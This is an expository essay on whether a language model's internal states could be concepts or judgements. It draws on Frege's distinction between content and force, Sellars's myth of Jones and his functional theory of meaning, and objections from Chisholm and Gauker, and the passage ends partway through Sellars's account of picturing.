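# Whether a neural network's internal states can be concepts or inner sentences that it judges true

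## The question and its terms

One influential account of thought models it on speech. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, held that to judge that something is so is to produce an inner, sentence-like episode that functions as an assertion. Jerry Fodor argued that the mind computes over sentences in a language of its own, while others think it works with something closer to maps. These accounts were about people and animals. Artificial neural networks that write fluent prose are a new test case, and researchers can record every number they compute. The question is whether any of this activity could be a judgement in Sellars's sense or, if not, whether any of it could be a concept or a state that is about something.

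### One sentence in several uses

A caretaker reports, "The door is locked." Her colleague says, "Suppose the door is locked." Someone else says, "If the door is locked, the key is at reception," which doesn't require an opinion on whether it is locked. A visitor asks whether the door is locked, and a tenant wishes it were. Philosophers say that these cases share a *content*, that the door is locked, but differ in *force*. Only the caretaker puts the content forward as true, so only she gives it *assertoric force*.

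The distinction comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918) separated grasping a thought from recognising it as true (judging), and both from making that recognition known (asserting). On his account, a yes-or-no question already contains the whole thought, and the answer "yes" puts it forward as true. Scientists often work in this order, framing a question, investigating it and judging only at the end. Frege put the same idea more briefly in an unpublished draft of 1897, printed in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, and added that "we can think without making a judgement". A person can also judge without speaking. A caretaker who tries a door, finds that it won't open and walks on in silence has judged that it is locked.

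Frege would not have accepted the tenant's wish as another use of the same thought, because he denied that the sense of a wish or a command can be true. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the American logician C. S. Peirce held that people can affirm, deny, doubt, ask, wish or command the same proposition without changing it. Peirce's wider usage is more convenient here.

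Frege also built the distinction into his logical notation of 1879, which Peter Geach and Max Black included in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952). A horizontal stroke before a formula marks a content that someone could judge to be true. A short vertical stroke at its left end marks that the writer does judge it to be true. Without the vertical stroke, the formula only presents an idea to the reader. Frege's example is a proof that opens "suppose the segments AB and CD were not equal". The "not" is part of what the mathematician supposes, and she denies nothing by writing it. Negation is therefore part of the content and not the opposite of assertion.

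Why believe that the content really does stay the same? Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, gave the argument that most philosophers now cite, under the name of "the Frege point". Consider this piece of reasoning:

1. If the door is locked, the key is at reception.
2. The door is locked.
3. So the key is at reception.

The speaker asserts "the door is locked" in the second line but not in the first. If the words had a different content when used without assertive force, the argument would rest on an ambiguity and the conclusion would not follow. The conclusion clearly does follow, so the words have the same content in both lines, and force is not part of that content.

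Geach concluded that no expression in ordinary language regularly carries assertoric force, apart from a few special phrases such as "the fact that". Even "it is true that" does not, since someone who says "if it is true that the door is locked, the key is at reception" asserts nothing about the door. In 1879 Frege mistakenly described his judgement sign as a predicate meaning "is a fact", but he later gave up that description. The form of a plain statement does not guarantee force either. An actor who says "the door is locked" on stage asserts nothing, so he is not lying if the stage door is open.

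The same applies to machines. Suppose researchers found a marker inside a machine that was equivalent to the word "true". If the marker also appeared whenever the machine worked through a mere supposition, it would be part of the content, and something else would have to supply the force. Philosophers disagree about what supplies it. Some look to the thinker's psychology, and others to norms that bind whoever makes a claim. Geach tentatively suggested that a thought is assertoric by default and loses this character only when it occurs as part of a more complicated thought.

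### What carries a content

The caretaker's report reaches her colleague as sound, but she could have conveyed the same content in German or in a note written in blue ink. The sound and the ink are *vehicles*, the physical items that carry the content. Vehicles have properties such as loudness, colour and number of words, while the content they carry can be true or follow from another content.

People most easily confuse a representation (the vehicle) with what it represents (its content) when they discuss structure. A lamp on a control panel might light up exactly when the door is locked and the alarm is on. The lamp indicates a combination of two conditions, but no part of it stands for the door and no part for the alarm. The English sentence "The door is locked and the alarm is on" does have such parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains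 that Fodor's claim was about vehicles, since he held that mental states themselves have constituents, in addition to any complexity in what they are about. A network that deals correctly with complicated contents might still work like the lamp.

A *concept* is a part of a thought that can recur in other thoughts. Someone who thinks that the door is locked uses a concept of being locked, and can use it again to think that the safe is locked or that no window is. Fodor took a concept to be an inner word together with what it stands for. Other accounts have different requirements, which is partly why people disagree about neural networks.

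A *judgement* is the act of taking a content to be true, the mental counterpart of assertion. It is one of the *intentional states*, which are states that are about something. The caretaker's belief about the door and the tenant's wish are also intentional states. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". Philosophers also call an intentional state a *propositional attitude* when a "that" clause can give its content, as in "she believes that the door is locked".

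*Mentalese* is the usual name for the inner language that Fodor and others propose. On their hypothesis, the caretaker has in her head a sentence that means the door is locked, made up of an inner word for the door and another for being locked. The tenant who wishes for a locked door has a sentence of the same type, but it plays a different role in reasoning and action. Following Stephen Schiffer, philosophers say that the caretaker's sentence is in her "belief box" and the tenant's is in a "desire box". Each box is a placeholder for a role that psychology has yet to describe. This picture fits Geach's point because it locates belief in the use of the sentence and adds no extra word to it. However, the term "belief box" only names the difference between believing and supposing, and doesn't explain it.

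### What a language model is

A neural network does arithmetic in layers of units, or "neurons". Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. A common choice of function replaces every negative number with zero, so the unit's output is 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the output would be 4. The outputs of a whole layer form a list of numbers, its *activation vector*, which is the input to the next layer.

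Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary bank program called SmartCredit, a neural network with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. When a customer named Lucie applies for a mortgage, the program takes in about 100,000 numbers about her and outputs 550, a poor credit score. Lucie then points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what *that* number means. The bank replies that no single point in the network means anything in particular and that only the network as a whole does, but this doesn't satisfy her. Unlike the 550, the 13,483 has no official reading, and neither do the activations of real networks.

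Programmers use an algorithm to set the network's weights. They run the network on examples and measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, a quantity called the *loss*. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. They repeat this an enormous number of times. SmartCredit's examples were millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same initial network, trained on other examples, could have ended up guessing people's favourite films.

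A language model is a neural network whose examples are text. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, it works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes the probability of each possible next token given those before it:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Given "the door is", the model might assign 0.5 to "locked" and 0.05 to "blue". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Here the loss is about 0.7 if the next token was "locked" and about 3.0 if it was "blue", and the larger loss leads to a larger adjustment of the weights. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs again on the result.

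Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. In a transformer, each token starts with a generic vector, and at each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. The vector for "locked" in "if the door is locked" therefore differs from the one in the flat statement "the door is locked", because it includes information from "if". Whether that information has anything to do with force is a separate question.

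Training on trillions of words produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is poor at conversation. Developers then train it further, or *fine-tune* it, first on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours replies that people find helpful, honest and harmless. Many recent models are also trained to write out a *reasoning trace* before answering.

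In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while it computes new activations for each input. A judgement is an event, as when the caretaker tries the handle and judges that the door is locked. Her belief that it is locked can persist afterwards, even while she sleeps. An inner episode of Sellars's kind is also an event, so it would have to be among the activations, while any standing beliefs a model had would have to depend on the weights.

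### Structure, content and force

When a language model processes "the door is locked", we can ask three questions about the resulting activations. The first is whether they have sentence-like *structure*, with parts that recur elsewhere and whose arrangement makes a difference. The second is whether they have *content*, meaning that they are about a door, or about anything. The third concerns *force*, or whether the model takes the door to be locked or only represents that content, as it might in a supposition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates content from belief in the same way. It grants that a model's internal states represent things and then asks whether any of them is a belief, a state whose standard of correctness is truth. An internal state could store the information that Paris is the capital of France without being knowledge.

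The three questions can have different answers for the same thing. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which starts the boiler. The strip has no sentence-like structure, since no part of the bend stands for the room and no other part for being cold. But it has a fair claim to content. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories have converged on requiring that a state carry information about some feature of the world and that the system use that information. To make room for error, such theories usually also require that the state have the function of tracking the feature, and for an artefact the designers' intentions might supply that function. The strip meets these conditions. If a candle heats it in a cold room, the boiler stays off because the strip misrepresents the room's temperature. Force is harder to assign. The bend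 leads to action, much as a belief does, but the thermostat cannot carry the content "the room is cold" without acting on it, so it cannot suppose anything. Someone who thinks that thoughts are assertoric by default might credit it with a primitive sort of force, but anyone who thinks that asserting requires a contrast with supposing will not.

A floor plan with a small padlock drawn at the door has parts, their arrangement matters, and it can be mistaken, so it has content. But it does not have the structure of a sentence, at least on a demanding view. According to the Encyclopedia's entry on the language of thought, maps do not seem to contain logical connectives, because the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. (Whether maps contain predicates is in dispute.) The plan can show a locked door, but it cannot show that *if* the door is locked, the key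 is at reception. The drawing alone also does not determine its force, because the same drawing could be a record of an existing building or an architect's proposal for a new one.

As a final case, suppose someone trying out a pen writes "the door is locked" on a card and drops it into a drawer, where nobody ever reads it. The writing has the structure of a sentence, and English gives it a content, but it has no assertoric force because the writer was not putting anything forward as true. The lack of a reader is not the reason, since a letter that gets lost may well contain assertions. The Encyclopedia's entry on assertion gives the similar case of an obsolete label on a bottle, which still presents something as true in a weak sense, although nobody is claiming it.

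### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

One argument would make further inquiry unnecessary if it succeeded. A language model is trained only to predict the next token. "The door is locked" appears in its training data in news reports, novels, conditionals and play scripts, and the loss is calculated the same way each time. On this argument, the model therefore only predicts tokens, and looking inside it for contents, let alone judgements, is pointless.

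Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the *redescription fallacy* and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks fine-tuning, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more basic, because it would still be a mistake if no model were ever fine-tuned. For example, two networks trained on the same objective might handle verbs differently, one making the verb agree with the nearest noun and the other with the grammatical subject. When the subject is right next to the verb, the networks make the same predictions and incur the same loss, although their internal states differ. After "The keys to the cabinet", however, the first would predict "is" and the second would correctly predict "are".

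The premise about force is weak as well. The text after "the door is locked" usually differs depending on whether the sentence is part of a report or follows "suppose", so a model that registers the difference will predict better. Training may therefore favour states that keep track of force. But this would not show that the model judges anything, because registering that a character in a novel asserts something is different from asserting it.

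Fluent answers also do not establish that a model makes inner judgements. Models memorise some of their training text and can succeed on a test by exploiting superficial regularities, so Millière and Buckner treat good performance as evidence of the underlying ability, but evidence that further tests can overturn. They also regard the facts about training as relevant. The data and the objective limit what a model can learn, and there are mathematical proofs that transformers of certain kinds cannot solve certain problems. Within those limits, researchers have to examine a particular network after training to find out what its states are.

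## Sellars's account of thoughts as inner sentences

Researchers looking for judgements inside a network need a description of judgement that could fit something other than a person. Sellars offers one that combines two claims. The first, from *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), is that thoughts are inner episodes that resemble utterances. The philosopher Tyler Burge later called that work "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. The second claim is that an utterance gets its meaning from its role in a language. Sellars took two decades to develop this claim, and *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974) gives a fairly compact late version.

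### The myth of Jones

Sellars was dissatisfied with two views of thinking. The older, Cartesian view was that thoughts are inner episodes which each person knows directly, and that words have meaning only because they express thoughts. The newer view, which he associated with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, was that talk about thoughts is talk about how people behave and would behave. Sellars objected to the newer view that people do not talk enough, aloud or in imagined words, to account for all the thinking they do. Defining thinking as intelligent behaviour of any kind would be circular, because we have to mention thinking to say what makes behaviour intelligent. He therefore kept the inner episodes, but derived the idea that a thought is about something from the idea that an utterance means something.

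Sellars makes his case with a story about prehistoric people who talk only about public objects and their public properties. Their language has "and", "not" and "all", and they can say that a branch would break if a child climbed on it, but they have no words for thoughts, feelings or sensations. Sellars then gives them a semantic vocabulary, so that they can say what an utterance means and whether it is true. He also gives them the habit of explaining what they observe by positing things that they don't observe, for example to explain why two things that look alike behave differently.

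A genius named Jones now appears among them. He notices that people act intelligently in silence as well as when they talk their way through a task. A hungry woman says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. The next day she finds another and eats it without a word. Jones proposes that on both days her eating was due to an inner episode, a sort of inner utterance of "Here is an edible object", which ended in audible speech only on the first day. Even then, according to Sellars, the real cause of her eating was the inner utterance, not the audible one.

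Jones's theory uses a *model* in the scientific sense. A physicist explains the pressure of a gas by positing molecules and thinking of them as small colliding balls. The model comes with a commentary that limits the likeness, for example by excluding the painted surface a ball might have. Jones models inner episodes on utterances in their semantic properties, so inner episodes also have meaning and are about things. In his commentary, he adds that inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. It also does not consist of imagined words, since Jones does not yet have the concept of a mental image.

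Jones also doesn't say what the episodes are made of. Sellars remarks that many people would already identify thoughts with events in the cerebral cortex "functioning along the lines of a calculating machine", and that Jones's theory leaves this possible. Sellars had language-using animals in mind, but the theory doesn't rule out an episode that consists of arithmetic, provided it plays the right functional role.

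Sellars warns that when people speak their minds, they are usually not using words as a tool to convey a thought they have already picked out. People can use speech that way, but Jones's theory does not require that they do. The theory allows that children learn to think as they learn to talk, and that they can think silently only once they talk well.

The last step in the story explains how people come to know their own thoughts. Tom watches Dick look at the clouds and reach for his coat, and says, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can use the same evidence to say, "I am thinking that it will rain." Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says such things and his behaviour supports them, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick gives fairly reliable reports without having to observe his own behaviour. The vocabulary that Jones introduced to explain other people's behaviour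 can now also be used to report one's own thoughts. Dick has privileged access to his thoughts, but the access is not absolute, because his behaviour still counts as evidence for or against his reports.

Sellars says very little about why this training should succeed. David Rosenthal, a philosopher at the City University of New York who defends most of the account, tries to explain it in *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (2025). He points out that "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" have different truth conditions, since one is about the weather and the other about the speaker. Yet when it is appropriate to say one, it is nearly always appropriate to say the other. Once people have Jones's vocabulary, they can get used to moving from the first sentence to the second without needing to look inward.

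### Functional classification and dot quotes

Jones takes his semantic vocabulary from talk about speech, so his theory needs an account of what that vocabulary means when people apply it to speech. Sellars denies that meaning is a relation. The statement that the German word "rot" means red resembles, on the surface, the statement that Cowley adjoins Oxford, which relates one place to another. This resemblance can lead people to conclude that meaning relates the word "rot" to a quality, and then to ask what sort of relation it is.

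Sellars's favourite example is "'Und' means and". There is no obvious object for "und" to be related to. The speaker is telling an English speaker that "und" works in German as "and" works in English. This is an unusual use of "and", because the word does not join anything here. The speaker displays it as a sample of a function that the listener has already mastered. The sentence is also not quite the same as "'Und' means the same as 'and'", which someone could learn without knowing what either word means.

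Sellars invented a notation for this use. Dots around a word form a general term that applies to any item, in any language, that functions as the word does in ours. "'Und' means and" becomes "'Und's are ·and·s", and "'Rot' means red" becomes "'Rot's are ·red·s". In this notation, "means" is a special form of "is". To say what a word means is to classify it by its function, as we classify carved pieces of bone when we call them pawns, whatever they are made of. Someone who studied two games played with different pieces might find that the same moves were correct in both, and conclude that the Dame of one was the Queen of the other.

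The notation extends to whole sentences and to Jones's inner episodes. An utterance of "Es regnet" is an ·it is raining·, and to say that Dick is thinking that it is raining is to say that something in Dick is an ·it is raining·, whatever it is made of. For a neural network to have this thought, one of its states would also have to be an ·it is raining·.

Functional classification is a matter of degree. Chess players can sensibly say that bishops are more like castles than like knights. Sellars likewise places sameness of meaning on a continuum with similarity of function. He imagines that Germans use "oder" only inclusively, so that "A oder B" is true when both A and B are true, while English speakers use "or" only exclusively. For some purposes we would still call "oder" an ·or·, and for others we would say only that it was similar to one. So the question of whether a network's state is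 a ·red· may have no answer until the person asking specifies which parts of the role of "red" matter.

If the meaning of a thought depends on its connections with all of a person's other thoughts, then no two people ever have the same thought, because no two people have exactly the same stock of thoughts. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this objection to theories that explain meaning by role. Rosenthal replies that most of the differences are too small to affect communication or behaviour, and that we call things the same colour or size without requiring a perfect match. This reply is reasonable for two adults who grew up speaking English, but it helps less with a network, whose connections might differ from a person's in ways that do affect behaviour.

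### From seeing rain to taking an umbrella

What is the function by which Sellars wants to classify words? He describes it by three kinds of move, and a short example contains all of them. Mara looks out of the window before leaving for work and talks to herself:

1. She sees the rain and says, "It's raining."
2. She continues, "So the street is wet, and I'll get soaked if I go out like this."
3. She says, "I'll take my umbrella," and takes it.

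In the first step she responds with words to something in her surroundings. Sellars calls this a *language entry transition*, and he includes responses to some of the speaker's own states. The second step is an *intra-linguistic move*, in which she goes from those words to further words, following a pattern of good inference. The third step ends with a *language departure transition*, in which she goes from saying "I'll take my umbrella" to taking it. Her remark counts as an ·it is raining· because of its place in the whole pattern of response, inference and action. If she said the same words whatever the weather, or concluded from them "So the street is dry", her listeners would begin to doubt that she meant the same thing by those words as they do.

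The pattern also includes what Mara does not say, which Sellars thought was the more important part. Suppose someone says "It is not raining" but is also disposed, when serious and with much depending on the weather, to say "It is raining and it is not raining". Sellars thought it would be absurd to classify this person's "not" as a real negation.

Mara's remarks are what Sellars calls *thinking-out-loud*, which is candid, spontaneous utterance with no audience in view. Thinking-out-loud is not a deliberate act. Sellars observes that a person can decide to look into the next room but cannot decide to take there to be a burglar in it. Similarly, Mara decides whether to look out of the window, but she doesn't decide to find that it is raining. A series of such steps can make up an action, such as pondering whether to go out, but no single step is an action.

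In his 1974 paper, Sellars works with a theory called Verbal Behaviorism, which he calls radically oversimplified. On this theory, to think that it is raining just is to say so the way Mara did, or to have a short-lived tendency to say so. Children learn to keep their thoughts to themselves, as if they acquired a general on-off switch for speech. Sellars uses the theory to show that people can describe and evaluate thinking-out-loud without first mentioning inner thoughts, as Jones's people did. A more detailed explanation then adds the inner episodes. If Mara looked out in silence on another morning and reached for her umbrella, then according to Jones she would go through inner counterparts of the same steps.

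### Parrots, thermometers and rules

A mercury thermometer responds reliably to warmth, and someone could train a parrot to squawk "This is red" at red things, but the thermometer has no concept of warmth and the parrot has no concept of red. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price had used the name "thermometer view" for the theory that "red" means red because it is grammatically a predicate and speakers respond to red objects with it. Sellars agreed that the word could not mean red without this connection to red objects, but he thought the connection was only one part of the word's complicated role.

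The parrot lacks the rest of the role. Shown a ripe tomato, it squawks "This is red", but it does not go on to say that the tomato isn't green, or choose the tomato over an unripe one because of what it has said. As Sellars explains in the later paper, a person who says the same words differs from the parrot in that the person's utterances cohere with each other and with their circumstances. The person does not add a private act of grasping the words' meaning; at this level, knowing what the words mean is knowing how to use them.

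Rosenthal thinks this may help explain some shortcomings of large language models, because he takes their dispositional connections to be "highly limited and local". He makes the remark in passing and gives no evidence for it. Experiments would have to show whether the connections in a given model are that limited, and the answer may differ between models.

Sellars sets a higher standard for observational *knowledge*. Suppose a man looks at a tie and says "This is green". His report has some authority if other people can infer from it that something green is in front of him. A thermometer reading has this much authority about the temperature. But Sellars holds that the man must also recognise the authority of his own report. He has to know that an utterance of "This is green" by someone like him, in normal light, is a reliable sign that something green is there.

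This looks like a regress. To know that his reports are reliable, the man would seem to need earlier observations, which would count as knowledge only if he already knew that his reports were reliable. Sellars answers that the man only has to know *now* that his reports are reliable. As evidence, he can cite past occasions when he said "This is green" in front of green things, even if he did not yet know anything on those occasions. On this view, when we call a state knowledge, we place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as we might describe its colour or its causes.

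The two standards would give different results for a child who says "red" at the right times, says "not green" when asked, and picks the red cup when told to. The child uses the words coherently but has no views about whether colour reports are reliable in normal light. Anyone who applies Sellars to a machine should therefore say whether they are asking if the machine has a concept or if it knows something by observation.

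A child cannot learn such a role by following a rule like "in the presence of red things, say 'red'", because it would first have to recognise that something was red, and so would already need the concept. Sellars avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of rule. An *ought-to-do* tells someone how to act. An *ought-to-be* states how things should be, and it can apply to someone who does not understand it. For example, people ought to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, although nobody can feel it by obeying an instruction. That children should respond to red things with "red" is an ought-to-be. Their parents understand it and infer that they ought to encourage some responses and correct others, and the child comes to conform without needing to understand the rule.

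Sellars calls the result *pattern-governed behaviour*. It shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced behaviour that fits the pattern and discouraged behaviour that does not. Natural selection did this for the dances of bees, and parents do it for children's speech. A child who says "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men" is inferring. Sellars denies that ordinary inference works by the more sophisticated reasoning "I am entitled to say the first, so I am entitled to say the second, and I now say it." Children later learn to talk about talk, which lets them criticise what they and others say and makes them full members of the linguistic community.

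Training a language model fits the general description of pattern-governed behaviour, since it strengthens some responses and weakens others. It is less clear that training teaches a model rules in Sellars's sense. The people who rank a model's answers have a view about how answers ought to be, but the next-token loss rewards the model for predicting whatever came next in the text, whether or not anyone thinks it ought to have.

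How much this matters depends on what the rules are. Sellars wrote in 1962 that language is "fraught with 'ought'", and he thought that a full understanding of speech, and so of thought, would have to include that "ought". Rosenthal argues that the rules are abstractions from very complex dispositions, which someone could in principle describe without using "ought". On Rosenthal's view, a network with the right dispositions would meet the standard on its own, whereas on Sellars's view somebody must also be in a position to hold the network to a rule. Robert Brandom, who developed this side of Sellars's work, explains assertion by the commitments that speakers take on.

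### When an inner episode is a judging

On Sellars's account, Mara judges that it is raining when two conditions hold. First, something happens in her that functions as an ·it is raining·, and this function gives it its content. Second, it happens as the inner counterpart of saying "It's raining" candidly and spontaneously, rather than as a recitation or a line in a play. She needs no second inner act of considering the content and assenting to it.

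Sellars makes this point against the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who divided a sentence into a "phrastic", which gives its content, and a "neustic", which marks it as a statement or a command. Sellars thought that uttering "2 + 2 = 4" assertively only seems to require two such components. People can also repeat or recite the sentence, so English describes each case with a verb and a quoted sentence (she asserted "2 + 2 = 4", she repeated "2 + 2 = 4"). This makes asserting look like something added to a neutral content, even when the person is simply thinking out loud. Sellars's position is close to Geach's tentative suggestion that a thought is assertoric by default.

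The phrase "assertoric force" comes more from Sellars's interpreters than from Sellars. In the passages where he explains thinking, he writes in 1956 of a response "having the force of 'This is red'" and in 1974 of uttering a sentence "assertively". Rosenthal says that Jones's people would posit an "assertoric" inner state to explain why someone asserts that it is raining, and he gives such states an attitude corresponding to the illocutionary force of the speech act. Illocutionary force is what makes an utterance a statement, a promise or an order. Rosenthal's wording departs from Sellars in one respect. Sellars added that by "assertively" he did not mean the illocutionary act of asserting, because that act is directed at other people and thinking-out-loud is not. For him, the inner episode shares with speech the candour of someone talking to nobody in particular.

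Sellars does not explain here how supposing differs from judging, but his three moves suggest an answer. If Mara only supposes that it is raining, the inner episode still leads to "so the street is wet", within the supposition. But she can suppose this without having seen any rain, and she does not fetch her umbrella as a result. Judging would then differ from supposing in its connections with perception and action, while the inferences stayed largely the same. Researchers could look for such a difference in a network if the network had anything that corresponded to perception and action.

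### Does Mentalese have words?

In "Notes on Intentionality" (1964), Sellars described thoughts as inner speech and called the inner language Mentalese, a word Rosenthal believes Sellars was the first to use. Rosenthal argues that Jones's reasoning does not support Fodor's stronger claim that thoughts are built out of inner words. Jones begins with what people mean by their utterances, and people mean something by a whole sentence, not by "the" or "wet" alone. People can also say most things in more than one way. "It's raining" and "Rain is falling" can express the same thought, and it would be arbitrary to credit the thought with the grammar of one and not the other. On this reading, an inner sentence resembles a spoken one in content and attitude, and perhaps in how "and" and "if" combine whole thoughts, but the resemblance need not go further.

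Sellars's later text is harder to fit to this reading. He says that a person who thinks out loud that the tie is green realises part of the function of the name and part of the function of the predicate, just as a move in chess realises part of the function of a pawn. Individual words therefore have roles in his account of speech, and if inner episodes resemble utterances in function, one might expect them to have recurring parts too. Rosenthal accepts that the account does not rule this out, and he mentions that Sellars expected the thoughts of English and Japanese speakers to differ in ways that reflect their languages. Jones's story establishes at most that inner episodes have content and play a role in behaviour, so determining their internal structure requires other evidence.

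Sellars complained that the traditional idea of inner speech confused what inner symbols do with what they are made of. The two are easy to separate for spoken words, because anyone can describe the sounds without mentioning their function. Philosophers often proposed that thoughts are made of mental images, but there do not seem to be enough images for this. Sellars held that thoughts, apart from their function, are processes in the nervous system, and that armchair philosophy could not supply the details.

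### Chisholm's objection

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought it was a mistake to explain the aboutness of thought by the meaning of speech, because speech gets its meaning from thought. He and Sellars debated the matter in letters that they published in the late 1950s, and Rosenthal quotes Chisholm's central claim: "thoughts would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities". Chisholm added that without thoughts, nothing would be about anything. On this view, a sentence in a book is about rain only because people use it to express thoughts about rain, much as a map is about a city only because someone made it or reads it that way.

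The reply depends on a distinction, which goes back to Aristotle, between what comes first in reality and what comes first in our understanding of it. The movements of molecules cause the pressure of a gas, but people understood pressure first and arrived at molecules by trying to explain it. Sellars similarly holds that thoughts come first in the order of *being*, since they cause speech and can occur without it. He puts speech first in the order of *knowing*, because people formed the concept of a thought by extending the concept of a meaningful utterance. He can therefore grant Chisholm that speech depends on thought.

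Chisholm's second argument was that if Jones's people reflected on their own statements about what utterances mean, they would see that these statements already imply something about the speakers' thoughts. Rosenthal answers that the statements seem to imply this to *us* because we learned Jones's theory as children and it has become second nature. Sellars had explained that what follows from such a statement can be described without mentioning thoughts. When an English speaker says that "Es regnet" means it is raining, the remark would not serve its purpose unless the causes and effects of "Es regnet" in Germany paralleled those of "It is raining" in England.

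Others have doubted that the story makes sense. It describes people who discuss the meaning and implications of what they say but have no idea that anyone thinks. According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, Ausonio Marras objected that this situation is incoherent, while Chisholm and Timm Triplett found it too implausible to take seriously. Marras's objection is the more serious one. Sellars wants to refute the claim that people *must* get their concept of thought from direct acquaintance with their own thoughts. He can do this with one coherent alternative that has some plausibility, even if nothing like it ever happened, but not with an incoherent story.

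Rosenthal defends Sellars more strongly than this modest reading requires. He maintains that Sellars meant the myth to outline how human beings really came to think about thinking, and that no rival explanation is available. If we learn what thoughts are by being conscious of them, he argues, we still need to explain how consciousness supplies the concept. He also thinks that calling the concept innate without independent evidence explains nothing. The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker because psychologists can look for independent evidence of innate concepts, and Rosenthal does not survey their findings.

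Much of this dispute can stay open when the question is about neural networks. The myth explains how people acquired the concept of a thought, and someone could reject it but keep the functional theory of what gives a particular episode its content. But Chisholm's claim that thought is the source of all aboutness bears directly on machines. If he is right and nothing inside a language model is a thought, then the model's text is about rain only in the way a book is, because of the thoughts of the people who write and read. If content is a matter of function, a state inside the model could have content in its own right.

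### Gauker's complaints

Christopher Gauker, who wrote his doctoral dissertation under Sellars at Pittsburgh, thinks the functional theory itself has a problem. In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, Gauker (2025) asks which rules give "dog" its meaning. One may infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog", but also from "x is a cat". One can't infer "x is a dog" from "x is a friendly, furry animal that yelps and growls", because some foxes might fit the description. There is also no plausible rule for responding to dogs with "That's a dog", since a dog may look like a sheep and a person may get only a glimpse of it. And no rule requires someone who says "This is a dog" to pet it, even if they are in the mood to pet a dog.

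In 1974 Sellars conceded that listing the rules for a word might be practically impossible, and said that this is why statements such as "'Rot' means red" are indispensable. They let us classify a word by comparing it with one we already know how to use. This method works less well for a network's activations than for German, which has millions of speakers who can help to translate it. No one uses the activations as a language, so no one has a speaker's feel for whether a given pattern is a ·dog·.

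Gauker's deeper worry is that Sellars doesn't adequately explain why the rules of a language, as a whole, help people find their way around and cooperate. Suppose a complete list of rules sorted animals sensibly into dogs, horses and pigs, but then required speakers to infer "How very nice!" from every classification and nothing else. People could follow all the rules perfectly and get no use out of the words. Sellars did believe that language also *pictures* the world, in a causal and map-like way, but Gauker notes that scholars have found it notoriously hard to reconcile that idea with the theory of rules.

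Gauker's main complaint concerns the kind of speech that Sellars chose as his model. In class, Sellars used to illustrate thinking-out-loud with a man who arrives at a mailbox, strikes his forehead and exclaims that he has forgotten to bring his letters. Neither this man nor the hungry woman in the myth is talking to anyone. Gauker objects that such remarks achieve nothing. The woman could have eaten without announcing that the object was edible, but telling a hungry companion who did not know would have done some good. Anyone who wants to understand how thinking produces useful results should therefore model it on conversation, where speech does so all the time.

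Gauker suggests that Sellars avoided modelling thought on conversation because he believed that conversation depends on ought-to-do rules, which speakers can follow only if they can already think about the circumstances in which the rules apply. An account of thought modelled on conversation would then presuppose thought. Gauker rejects this view of conversation. When a tourist asks him the way to St Peter's church, he answers at once, without considering the tourist's intentions or forming any elaborate intention of his own. Conversation also poses a practical difficulty, because it has even fewer rules that anyone could write down. If someone says there is firewood next to the white boulder, for example, no rule determines what the listener must do about it.

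The texts support Gauker's description of Sellars, who says plainly that thinkings-out-loud are not social acts. This choice has some merit, because a theory that models judging on speech needs speech in which people say what they think. People lie to each other, flatter each other and say things for effect, whereas someone alone at a mailbox has little reason to say anything but what he thinks. However, the directions to the church in Gauker's example are just as candid, and Sellars could have included conversations like that one while still excluding lies.

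## Maps and activation spaces as an alternative to inner sentences

Sellars's three kinds of move explain how a thought gets its meaning, but he did not think they fully explained how thinking stays connected to the world. In "Being and Being Known" (1960), he approached this problem by imagining a robot that emits high-frequency radiation and uses the echoes to detect the layout of its surroundings and its own body. It records its "observations" on a tape, adds "inferences" by deduction and induction, and guides its "conduct" by resolutions that engineers have wired into it. (The quotation marks are Sellars's, since he is describing a machine in human terms.) As the robot wanders, it adjusts better and better to its environment. *In Defense of Picturing* (Sachs 2018) reduces the design to a short causal chain in which the robot detects something, changes its own states in response, and behaves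 differently as a result.

### Picturing and meaning

Sellars says that the robot comes to contain a *picture* of its environment. Picturing, in his sense, is a relation between two systems of related items, which need not look alike. Suppose the robot rolls down a corridor past a lamp and, two metres further on, a chair. It prints an L on its tape and, two centimetres further along, a C. The distance between the marks corresponds to the distance between the objects. Like a map, a picture can be more or less adequate, and a tape with a three-centimetre gap would be a worse picture of the same corridor. The objects must also have caused the picture, so if a printing fault had produced the same marks, the tape would not picture anything.

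Sellars contrasts picturing with *signifying*, his word here for meaning. He regards meaning as a matter of function, not a relation to an object. The L can be in the right place on the tape without functioning as the word "lamp" does in English. Conversely, the German word "und" means "and" but pictures nothing in the corridor.

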